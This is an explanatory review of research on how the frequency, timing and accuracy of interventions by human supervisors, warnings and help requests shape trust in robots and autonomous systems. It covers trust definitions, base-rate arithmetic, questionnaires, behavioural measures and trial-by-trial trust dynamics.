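# How the frequency, timing and accuracy of interventions shape trust in robots and other autonomous systems

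## What is trust in a robot, and when is an intervention a false positive?

Robots and other autonomous systems, from self-parking cars to software agents, carry out tasks without a person directing every movement. Most still work with people close by. A supervisor watches the system and can correct it, stop it or take over. Some machines also monitor the person, and sound a warning or apply the brakes when the person seems about to make a mistake. An intervention is any act by which one partner interrupts, corrects or overrides the other during the task. The number, timing and correctness of interventions affect how much the person trusts the machine, and that trust affects whether the person steps in next time. According to Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, research on the subject grew quickly from the 1980s, at first mostly in the military,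 aviation, banking and manufacturing.

### Trust is an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust, which is a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. By this definition, people need to trust a machine only when they are unsure what it will do and could lose something if it fails. Many robotics researchers have adopted this wording, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021).

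Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See chose "attitude" to keep trust separate from the behaviour it may produce, because trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. A factory worker may believe that a robot arm rarely drops parts, trust it for that reason, intend to leave it alone, and then do so. But an operator who trusts an autopilot may not have time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do.

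People's stated trust in a machine is only loosely linked to their dependence on it, meaning how often they use it or go along with it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study with six participants, so the average is more informative than any single figure. Patton and Wickens (2024), in the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, add that when experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe operators who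 reported high trust but chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload.

With warning systems, researchers divide the behaviour further. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated compliance from reliance. A driver who brakes when the collision alarm sounds is complying. A driver who assumes that the road is clear because the alarm is silent is relying. The same driver can do a lot of one and little of the other, which becomes important when false alarms and missed hazards affect the two differently. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.)

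### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Too much trust for the system's reliability is overtrust, and too little is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) discusses several examples of a car that parks itself. Suppose the car handles ordinary parking bays well but cannot recognise the unprotected soil around a street tree. A driver with calibrated trust lets the car park itself in an ordinary bay but takes the wheel near the tree. An overtrusting driver looks at a phone while the car rolls over the roots. An undertrusting driver stops the car at every turn of the wheel, so parking takes longer than it would by hand.

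The driver near the tree is showing what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting particular abilities of a system separately instead of holding one opinion about the whole machine. They also distinguish resolution, the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. A driver who trusts an excellent parking system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, and that trust will be badly calibrated for at least one of them.

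Both kinds of error can cause losses. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

### Who steps in, and whose mistakes become visible

Interventions come in three kinds, and a person learns something different about the machine from each.

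A supervisor decides whether to take over from a robot by predicting what it will do. The intervention can be as mild as Herrmann's driver pausing the parking manoeuvre until a group of preschoolers has passed, or as thorough as parking the car by hand. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human corrections, includes this prediction in its model of the supervisor, because people have to intervene before they see the robot's action. If supervisors hold back too long, they see the robot's errors. Unnecessary interventions are much harder to recognise, because once the supervisor has taken over, nobody finds out whether the robot would have coped.

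The machine determines when to give a warning, and the person decides whether to comply. An override, such as automatic emergency braking, acts without waiting for the person to agree. People can easily see the machine's mistakes, such as an alarm on an empty road or silence before a near miss, whereas a correct warning exposes a mistake by the person.

A help request reverses the roles again, because the robot pauses and the person decides what happens next. Some measure of the robot's uncertainty usually triggers the request. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the trade-off designers face between completing more tasks and burdening people with unnecessary requests. The person sees how often the robot is unsure, whether the question was worth asking, and any failure that occurs when the robot does not ask. The person's answer may also be wrong, though this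 may not become clear until later.

### Four possible outcomes

Whoever steps in, there are two questions to settle: whether the task was heading for failure, and whether anyone intervened.

| | Task was heading for failure | Task would have gone well |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention** | Needed intervention | False positive |
| **No intervention** | Miss | Correct restraint |

A false alarm is a false positive in the form of a machine's warning. Some false alarms make more sense to people than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee use "false alarm" only for random activations that the driver cannot interpret. They use "unnecessary alarm" when the algorithm detects a hazard but the driver does not consider it one. Both belong in the top right cell if the drive would have gone well without the alarm, but the driver can see what triggered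 it only when the alarm is of the unnecessary kind.

Whether an intervention was a false positive depends on what would have happened without it, and in ordinary life there is often no way to check. Researchers can get around this by building a task in which they know what the robot would have done. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018), twelve people supervised simulated robots that drove back and forth among obstacles. The robots detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. Participants could remove an obstacle before a robot hit it, and the researchers counted a removal as a false positive if every nearby robot had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it. They treated a fall in false positives as a sign of greater trust. Yet when they changed the robots' driving so that false positives fell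 by about 40%, participants' trust ratings did not rise significantly. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring people's trust from their behaviour alone.

On public roads, the nearest substitute is simulation. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each disengagement (any event that ended automated driving), they simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulated car made no contact with anything. Only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety, so this figure is not the share of the operators' safety takeovers that were false positives.

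The simulations also depend on assumptions about other road users. Schwall and colleagues give the example of an automated car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulation lets the automated car keep slowing but moves the following car exactly as it moved in reality, the two may collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore had to model how that driver would have reacted.

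Simulators allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can save a moment in a robot's run and return to it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers restored saved moments and let the robot either carry on or perform a scripted recovery, more than 128,000 times in all. One model failed in 66 of 481 runs on a demanding set of tasks. In 14 of those 66, there was at least one moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. Whether a robot is heading for failure is therefore a matter of probability, and an intervention can come too late or use the wrong remedy.

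### Why most interventions can be needless

An overseer, human or machine, can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it steps in. Suppose 20 of 1,000 robot actions would fail without intervention. An overseer that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly steps in on 5% of the other 980 makes 18 needed interventions and 49 false positives. It misses 2 failures and correctly leaves 931 actions alone. The positive predictive value, the share of interventions that were needed, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

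The cause is the low base rate, or frequency, of failure. There are 49 times as many harmless actions as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many errors. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were heading for failure, the same overseer would make 180 needed interventions and 40 needless ones, and the positive predictive value would be 82%. If the robot improved until only 5 were, that value would drop to about 8%, so the overseer would look worse despite being equally skilled.

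*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Better detection helps, but the improvement has to be large. In the example with 20 failures, the overseer would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 1.8% to be right in half of its interventions.

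### When stepping in is worth it

Whether 27% is a bad figure depends on how much is lost by stepping in and how much by a failure. Suppose that stepping in always causes a loss c, in time, attention or a delayed task, and always prevents the failure. An unprevented failure causes a loss L. If the probability of failure is p, holding back causes an average loss of pL. Stepping in causes a smaller loss when c < pL, so the rule is to step in when p > c/L.

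If a scrape is 20 times as bad for the owner of the self-parking car as a pause, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the chance of a scrape is 10% on each of ten occasions, pausing every time does 10c of harm and prevents, on average, one scrape that would do 20c. On average, nine of the ten pauses are needless, but the driver was right to make all ten given what they knew. A supervisor who wanted no false positives would have to wait until failure was certain, and would let more scrapes happen as a result.

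In the example of 1,000 actions, the overseer's interventions cost 67c and prevent 18 failures, which is better than never intervening if a failure costs more than about 3.7 times as much as an intervention. Some of the 67 interventions may still not have been worthwhile, because the chance of failure can be well below the threshold in individual cases even when the average is above it. In the game that McPherson and colleagues designed, removing an obstacle cost half as much as a crash, so the threshold was 1/2. A robot approaching an obstacle had a 20% chance of not having detected it, so a player who knew only that should have waited for the robot's movement to show whether it had.

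Trust affects the rule through p, the probability of failure, which the supervisor has to estimate. A supervisor who overtrusts the robot will underestimate p and miss failures, while one who undertrusts it will overestimate p and produce more false positives than an accurate estimate would. Some false positives would remain even with perfect calibration, so we can't conclude from their number alone that a supervisor trusts the robot too little.

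Similar arithmetic applies to help requests. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person one question. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 1 unit, the robot should ask unless it has at least an 82% chance of being right. At 6 units that threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports the same pattern for robots that hand decisions to a person. The best policy is never to hand over when the penalty for an error is small compared with that for a handover, and to hand over often when it is 20 times as large. In both calculations, somebody has to choose the penalties.

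The c/L rule assumes that intervening always works and never does damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) dropped both assumptions in *The Intervention Paradox*, a study of AI agents monitored by a critic, a second model that interrupted whenever it predicted failure. They measured the recovery rate r, the share of otherwise failing tasks that interruptions rescued, and the disruption rate d, the share of otherwise successful tasks that interruptions ruined. Interrupting raises the success rate only when the failure rate p > d/(r + d). On a set of simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interruptions could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and interruptions raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. On easier tasks, the same critic lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 points,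 even though it was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones.

A fuller rule, which includes c and L again, is to step in when p > (c/L + d)/(r + d). When r = 1 and d = 0, the threshold is c/L, as before. If interventions rescue 80% of failing tasks (r = 0.8) and spoil 10% of sound ones (d = 0.1), the parking driver's threshold rises from 5% to about 17%.

A monitor may also need a very low false positive rate to be worth using. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated what happens when every alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs before the needless resets took more time than it saved. None of the real monitors they tested showed an advantage over never intervening. The limit is so tight because a failure in these simulations only wasted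 some time before the robot reached the end of its allotted steps and tried again. L would be much larger for a robot that could break something or hurt someone, so a supervisor would have good reason to accept many more false alarms.

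## How do researchers measure trust during a joint task?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They either ask people to rate their trust or infer it from what people do. Patton cites a literature review that found more than 30 measures in use, and their results do not always match.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. Four questionnaires come up repeatedly in work on robots and automation.

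| Questionnaire | Length and scoring | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale | 12 items, each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") | Seven items on trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five on distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" |
| Muir's scales | A few ratings, often out of 10, which researchers average or report separately | How predictable and dependable the machine is, how much faith the person has that it will cope in future, and overall trust |
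| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) | 40 items, or 14 in the short form, each from 0% to 100%; the score is the average, with negative items reversed | The share of the time that the robot will, for example, act consistently, provide feedback or malfunction |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 items in the first version and 20 in a later one, each from 0 to 7, with a "does not fit" option | Words such as "reliable", "capable", "sincere" and "ethical", in separate groups for ability and moral character |

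Muir wrote her scales for people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, and they mostly concern whether the machine does its job. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust also covers sincerity and ethics, which may make sense for a care robot but hardly for a warehouse arm. People can answer "does not fit" instead of rating the arm's sincerity, so no number for it enters the score. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI gives a percentage, but a score of 80 does not mean that the person expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time, because the average includes items on feedback and communication.

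Jian's scale is the most widely used of the four. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether it measures one attitude, running from distrust to trust, or two. They showed 1,485 people in the United States a short video of a self-driving car and another of a chatbot, one of which worked well while the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers then used factor analysis, which examines which of the participants' answers rise and fall together. A model that separated trust from distrust fitted better than a single-attitude model, which fitted poorly, but it still missed one of the usual criteria for a good fit. The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other.

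Researchers score the 12-item trust scale in two ways. Some reverse the distrust items and average all 12, while others keep separate trust and distrust scores. Suppose one supervisor averages 6 on the trust items and 4 on the distrust items, and another averages 5 and 2.6. Both have a combined score of about 5.2, but the first is much warier. If the first supervisor intervened more often, the combined scores would hide the difference in distrust that might explain it.

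Part of the split may come from the wording, since all the distrust items are negative and people sometimes answer negative statements differently. Scharowski and colleagues found that positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. This suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole split, though the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words. The study is also limited because participants only watched videos. They had nothing to lose if the car failed, whereas Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability.

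Researchers also change the questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the items, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers then check whether the altered version still measures the same thing. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) also describe the validation of these questionnaires as highly variable.

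A researcher who subtracts a trust score taken before a task from one taken afterwards may be comparing two somewhat different attitudes. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale (2024)* started from Lee and See's model, in which trust rests on what a machine does, how it works and why its makers built it. People's answers after using a product fell into three dimensions that matched the model. Their initial trust, before they used it, had only two dimensions and needed different items in the final scale.

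A total trust score can also hide which aspects of trust changed. In Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and reported how many were left. When the robot first failed, the average rating for meeting the needs of the task fell by 45 points out of 100, while overall trust fell by 19.5. After the robot apologised, ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Someone deciding whether to take over from the robot needs to know how competent it is.

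In a small pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), participants solved puzzles with a talking robot. A version that offered encouragement and help when people seemed to struggle received higher trust ratings than one that mostly answered questions, although the two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ. When communication broke down, the emotional parts of the trust rating fell more than judgements of reliability did. Some of what people report as trust may be closer to how pleasant they found the exchange.

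Many studies don't use a standard questionnaire. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 papers on trust in robots. Nine used custom questions, such as how trustworthy the robot appeared, seven used validated scales, eight combined several methods, and three relied on interviews or other self-reports. The other seven were literature reviews. Of the 27 papers that measured trust, then, a third used custom questions and about a quarter used validated scales, not counting the combined studies that also included them. The preprint is carelessly edited, and its introduction contains an unrelated paragraph about a sales-forecasting competition, but it names the papers in each category, so readers can check the counts.

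Custom questions may suit the task better than a scale designed for another machine, but it is hard to compare a one-point drop on one researcher's question with a one-point drop on another's.

### Asking during the task

A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show when trust changed. Someone who rates their trust in a robot at 60 out of 100 may have felt that way throughout, or may have trusted it completely until it dropped something two minutes before the end. Heron and Lau make this criticism of much of the research on human-robot collaboration.

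Researchers can track trust during a task by asking people to rate it repeatedly. Yang and colleagues had people rate their trust on a slider after every trial, which let the researchers calculate how much each success or error changed the rating. Naderi and colleagues repeated the 14-item Trust Perception Scale-HRI, and they report item scores for seven points in the session, or 98 answers per person. The questionnaire shows which beliefs changed, but people can set a slider in seconds.

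Even a slider can disturb the task, because it takes a supervisor's eyes and hands away from the robot, perhaps just as something is going wrong. A pause also gives a busy person time to rest and think. Repeated questions may lead people to look for reasons why their trust should have changed, or to keep their answers consistent with earlier ones. In a study of interventions, each question is also an interruption, so if participants become irritated, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the robot's help requests or the trust questions caused it.

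In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let 65 participants rate their trust whenever they liked, using a slider that stayed on the screen below the video. The participants directed a robot arm that moved coloured cubes onto a rack in a simulated space station. The robot ran one of two programs, which the screen identified by name. One always put the cube in the right place, and the other put it in the wrong place half the time. On average, ratings rose by 16.3 points out of 100 during grasps by the accurate program and fell by 14.7 during grasps by the other.

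People used the slider in only 556 of the 2,061 grasps, or 27%. To find out what determined the timing, the researchers fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to those 556. This model estimates how likely someone who has not yet responded is to respond at a given moment, and how much other factors multiply that likelihood. People mostly waited to see the outcome before giving their rating. Once the robot had placed the cube, they were about 7 times as likely to respond at any given moment during the first three grasps of a trial, and about 10 times as likely during the last. The level of trust and whether the robot succeeded made almost no difference to the timing.

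The model explains when people moved the slider within the grasps in which they used it, but not why they left it alone in the other 73% of grasps. Their trust may not have changed, or they may have been busy, since the next grasp began about 10 seconds after the cube was placed. Most ratings came during the final grasp of a trial, which had no such deadline. One participant moved the slider to see whether it would affect the robot. Letting people rate their trust at any time disrupts the task less than questioning them regularly, but a researcher who treats an untouched slider as steady trust may be wrong.

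### Inferring trust from behaviour

Behaviour is a convenient measure of trust because a computer can record every correction, glance and delay without asking people any questions. But each of these also has causes other than trust.

The intervention rate is the number of times a supervisor corrects or stops the robot in a given number of runs. It can change for reasons other than trust, so a low rate doesn't necessarily indicate trust. The same supervisor has good reason to step in more readily if the robot starts carrying glasses instead of sponges. Boredom can raise the rate if a supervisor with nothing to do takes the controls for a change, or lower it if the supervisor stops paying attention and misses a failure. Experience also complicates the measure, because some experienced users of AI agents both delegate more and interrupt more. The count of false positives that McPherson and colleagues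 used as a sign of trust would also change if the stakes did.

Takeovers, in which the person assumes full control, also depend on self-confidence. In experiments on warehouse management and ship detection, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A skilled driver might trust a car's steering and still prefer to steer. Patton also describes an earlier study in which operators felt more confident in their own performance if they had done the task by hand before using the automation. Two groups could therefore take over at different rates because they practised in a different order.

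Researchers also commonly measure how long people watch the machine, usually with an eye tracker. Someone who trusts a robot should need to check on it less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found this pattern for trust in the machine's performance, but not for trust in how the machine worked or in its purpose.

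Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, based on an average correlation of −0.31 between the two. That average comes from only three correlations, two from a study with 35 participants and one from a study with six. Patton left out a fourth result, from 45 people who had to click to see more information before accepting the automation's advice. In that study the more trusting people checked more often (a correlation of 0.35), and including it weakens the average to −0.14. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since clicking takes more effort than glancing, but there are too few studies to settle the matter.

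Workload is the main alternative to trust as an explanation for changes in monitoring. In one experiment that Patton reviews, people looked at the automated task less when they had more to do, but their trust did not change. In another, a heavier workload made people look less and trust less. Someone with only the eye-tracking data from the second experiment would have concluded that trust had risen.

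Response time has a similar weakness. A person who doubts a warning may hesitate before acting on it, but so may a person who is distracted or has more to read. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 people to identify the hostile ship among six on a screen. An automated aid highlighted the most likely one and gave half of the participants a one-sentence explanation as well. When the explanation first appeared, those participants took 2.3 seconds to make their next move, up from 1.7 seconds for the previous one. The delay probably came from reading. It was not a sign of low trust, because this group gave the aid higher trust ratings at the end than the group without explanations.

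Some researchers record heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity instead. Naderi and colleagues note that these signals are also hard to interpret because their relationship with trust is complex.

Arithmetic can remove one source of confusion, which is how well the supervisor can recognise trouble. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates that ability from a general readiness to act. Let H be the share of failing runs in which the supervisor steps in, and F the share of sound runs. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

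- ability to tell failing runs from sound ones = z(H) − z(F)
- readiness to step in = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose Ana steps in on 90% of failing runs and 30% of sound ones, while Ben steps in on 70% and 10%. Both have the same ability to tell failing runs from sound ones, about 1.81, but Ana's readiness to step in is 0.38 and Ben's is −0.38. Because of that greater readiness, Ana produces three times as many false positives on the same runs. Low trust could explain her readiness, but so could a greater fear of breakages. The calculation therefore narrows the possible explanations but doesn't establish that trust is the cause. It also requires researchers to know which runs would have failed, so it works best in simulators.

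### How closely ratings and behaviour agree

If ratings and behaviour both measured trust well, people who reported more trust would also depend on the machine more. Patton's average correlation of 0.15 suggests only a weak link between the two, but Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a closer one. Their participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an automated adviser, then rated their trust on a 10-point scale. In the first experiment, with 72 students, trust and compliance had a correlation of 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 in the group that saw the adviser's confidence in each recommendation and 0.67 in the group that did not.

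The correlation of 0.45 is not fully independent of Patton's average, which includes an earlier report of the same experiment. It is also imprecise, because with only 72 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.62. Still, all three of Pharmer and colleagues' correlations are well above 0.15, so the strength of the link probably varies a good deal between tasks.

Poor measurement could explain part of the gap between trust and behaviour. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

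observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

A reliability of 1 means a measure has no random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.45. Likewise, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.21, so better questionnaires alone would not turn Patton's average into a strong relationship.

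In the ship experiments, compliance also changed for reasons that an overall trust rating does not capture. Students first learned a navigation rule that generally meant turning right to pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they followed 82% of the adviser's correct recommendations to turn right, but only 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left. They may have trusted the advice less when it went against the rule, or simply felt more comfortable following the rule, and a single rating at the end cannot distinguish between these explanations.

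Trust can also change while behaviour stays almost the same. In the experiment by Patton, Wickens and colleagues, explanations raised the average trust rating from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, but compliance did not differ significantly (86% without explanations and 88% with them). Compliance is hard to interpret here because the aid was usually right, and a person could agree with it after working out the answer alone. The researchers therefore also looked at the trials on which the aid was wrong. People followed it on 71% of those trials, and explanations again made no significant difference.

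Trust may still affect what people do. Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of a machine's reliability on how much people depended on it. Most of the correlations compare one person with another, which makes a link harder to detect because people use rating scales differently. One supervisor may give a 7 to the same level of trust that another rates a 5. For research on interventions, it is more useful to know whether a supervisor steps in more often after their own trust has fallen, which requires several ratings from each person.

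### A measurement plan for a study of interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether needless warnings reduce trust and change how often people take over. Participants could supervise a simulated robot arm that packs fragile parts. Each person watches 60 runs, 12 of which would fail without help. A monitor warns the person when it predicts a failure, and the person can take over at any time, even without a warning. When someone takes over, the simulator also continues a hidden copy of the run without the takeover, so the researcher can tell whether the takeover was needed.

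Two groups see the same runs but receive different warnings. The monitor correctly warns both groups in 10 of the 12 failing runs, but it gives false alarms in 4 of the 48 sound runs for one group and in 20 for the other. The positive predictive value is therefore 71% in the first group and 33% in the second, while the number of misses is the same. Participants know from the start that they lose 10 points for a failure and 3 for a takeover. If a takeover always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 30%. Warnings in the second group are just above that threshold, so people who begin to ignore them will lose points by doing so.

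Before the main task, participants practise packing by hand for the same length of time, then rate their confidence in doing it themselves and their initial trust. The analysis adjusts for differences in initial trust but doesn't subtract it from later trust scores, because the later questionnaire may measure something different.

After every fifth run, when the arm is idle, participants give four quick ratings:

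- their trust in the arm, from 0 to 100
- their trust in the monitor, from 0 to 100
- how many of the next 10 runs they expect the arm to fail without help
- how hard they are working

Participants rate the arm and the monitor separately because false alarms may reduce trust in the monitor without affecting trust in the arm. The question about the next 10 runs can be used to check calibration because it has a correct answer, about 2, whereas a trust rating of 70 can't be marked right or wrong. A third of the participants in each group answer these questions only at the end. If they take over at a different rate from the others, the questions have probably affected behaviour.

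The computer sorts every run into one of the four outcomes and separates runs with a warning from runs without one, so that the researcher can measure compliance and reliance separately. A simple count of takeovers would be misleading because the second group receives more than twice as many warnings. The computer also records the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the takeover, and an eye tracker records how much of each run people spend watching the arm.

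At the end, participants rate the arm on Jian's 12 items, and the researcher scores trust and distrust separately. The researcher then replays three of each person's takeovers and asks why they stepped in. Some will say they expected a failure. Others may admit they were bored or wanted to see what would happen, reasons the researcher could not learn from any of the recorded measures.

The main analysis tests whether a person makes more unnecessary takeovers in the five runs after their trust in the arm falls below their own average, controlling for workload, self-confidence and the failures they have recently seen. Comparing people with one another would require a larger sample. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.45 requires fewer than 40 participants, but the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 requires about 350. The researcher should also choose one main measure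 of trust and one of behaviour before collecting data, because with this many measures, at least one is likely to differ between the groups by chance.

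## How does trust change after each success or error?

Lee and Moray (1992) made an influential early attempt to track trust from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. Over three days, they completed 10 practice trials and 50 main ones, and rated their trust out of 10 after each. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

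Lee and Moray built a model in which trust depends on earlier trust, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if the pump has just failed and 0 otherwise. The first term makes trust slow to change. If a were 0.9 and a fault lowered someone's trust by 2 points, 1.8 points of the loss would remain after the next trial, and about half would remain after seven trials. So an operator may keep distrusting a pump for some time after it starts working properly again.

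The experiment had only two faults in 50 trials, so it couldn't show whether people react strongly to errors in general or only to rare ones. Manzey and colleagues (2012) found a similar drop in trust, but their participants also saw just one or two failures, among 20 successes.

### Errors cost more trust than successes earn

Yang and colleagues tested an automated aid that failed much more often. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then gave them an unrelated memory task. In each of 40 trials, participants then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. The aid recommended one of the pictures, participants made a final choice, and the computer told them whether that choice was right. They ended each trial by rating their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Participants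 knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(The table omits two combinations that almost never occurred, in which the person went against their own first answer and the aid's matching advice.)

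Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice. The fairest comparisons hold the person's own answers constant. When both of the person's answers were right, trust rose by 1.2 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 after wrong advice. When both were wrong, it rose by 1.6 and fell by 4.2. Trust changed about three times as much after an error as after a success, even though errors were common.

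The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes in trust. Participants ended up trusting a less reliable aid less mainly because it made more errors. The changes also varied a lot between participants. After wrong advice, the standard deviation was about as large as the average change, so some participants' trust must have barely moved.

### The same error can cost different amounts

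Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck or someone else affected the result. Yang and colleagues found it among people who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. Their trust fell by 5.0 points when their final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 when it was right, although the advice was equally bad in both cases.

Another possible explanation is that the people who ended up wrong trusted the aid more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose. They had given up a correct answer to follow its advice, while the others had ignored it. Because participants chose whether to follow the advice, the experiment can't separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of having relied on the aid.

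The outcome made no significant difference when the advice was correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for helping them avoid a mistake, but they did not test this explanation.

Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judged the aid by comparison with their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points, compared with 4.2 when it had been wrong), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers treat the contrast effect as irrational. It may be partly sensible, though, because the questions people got wrong were probably harder, and getting a harder question right shows more ability.

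Trust can also depend on how the robot reacts to its own error. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved shape puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it apologised and said that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on as though nothing had happened. Explaining and correcting the error did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology did. After a 15-second freeze, the robot's reaction made no significant difference to trust.

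### Small changes add up

By the end of the picture experiment, people with a more reliable aid trusted it more, but which increase in reliability appeared to matter more depended on the measure. Average slider ratings after the last trial were 57, 74 and 82 for the aids with 70%, 80% and 90% reliability. The step from 70% to 80% added 17 points on the slider but less than 4 on either of the two questionnaires that followed, which Yang and colleagues adapted from Jian's and Muir's scales. The step from 80% to 90% added 8 points on the slider and 16 on Muir's scale.

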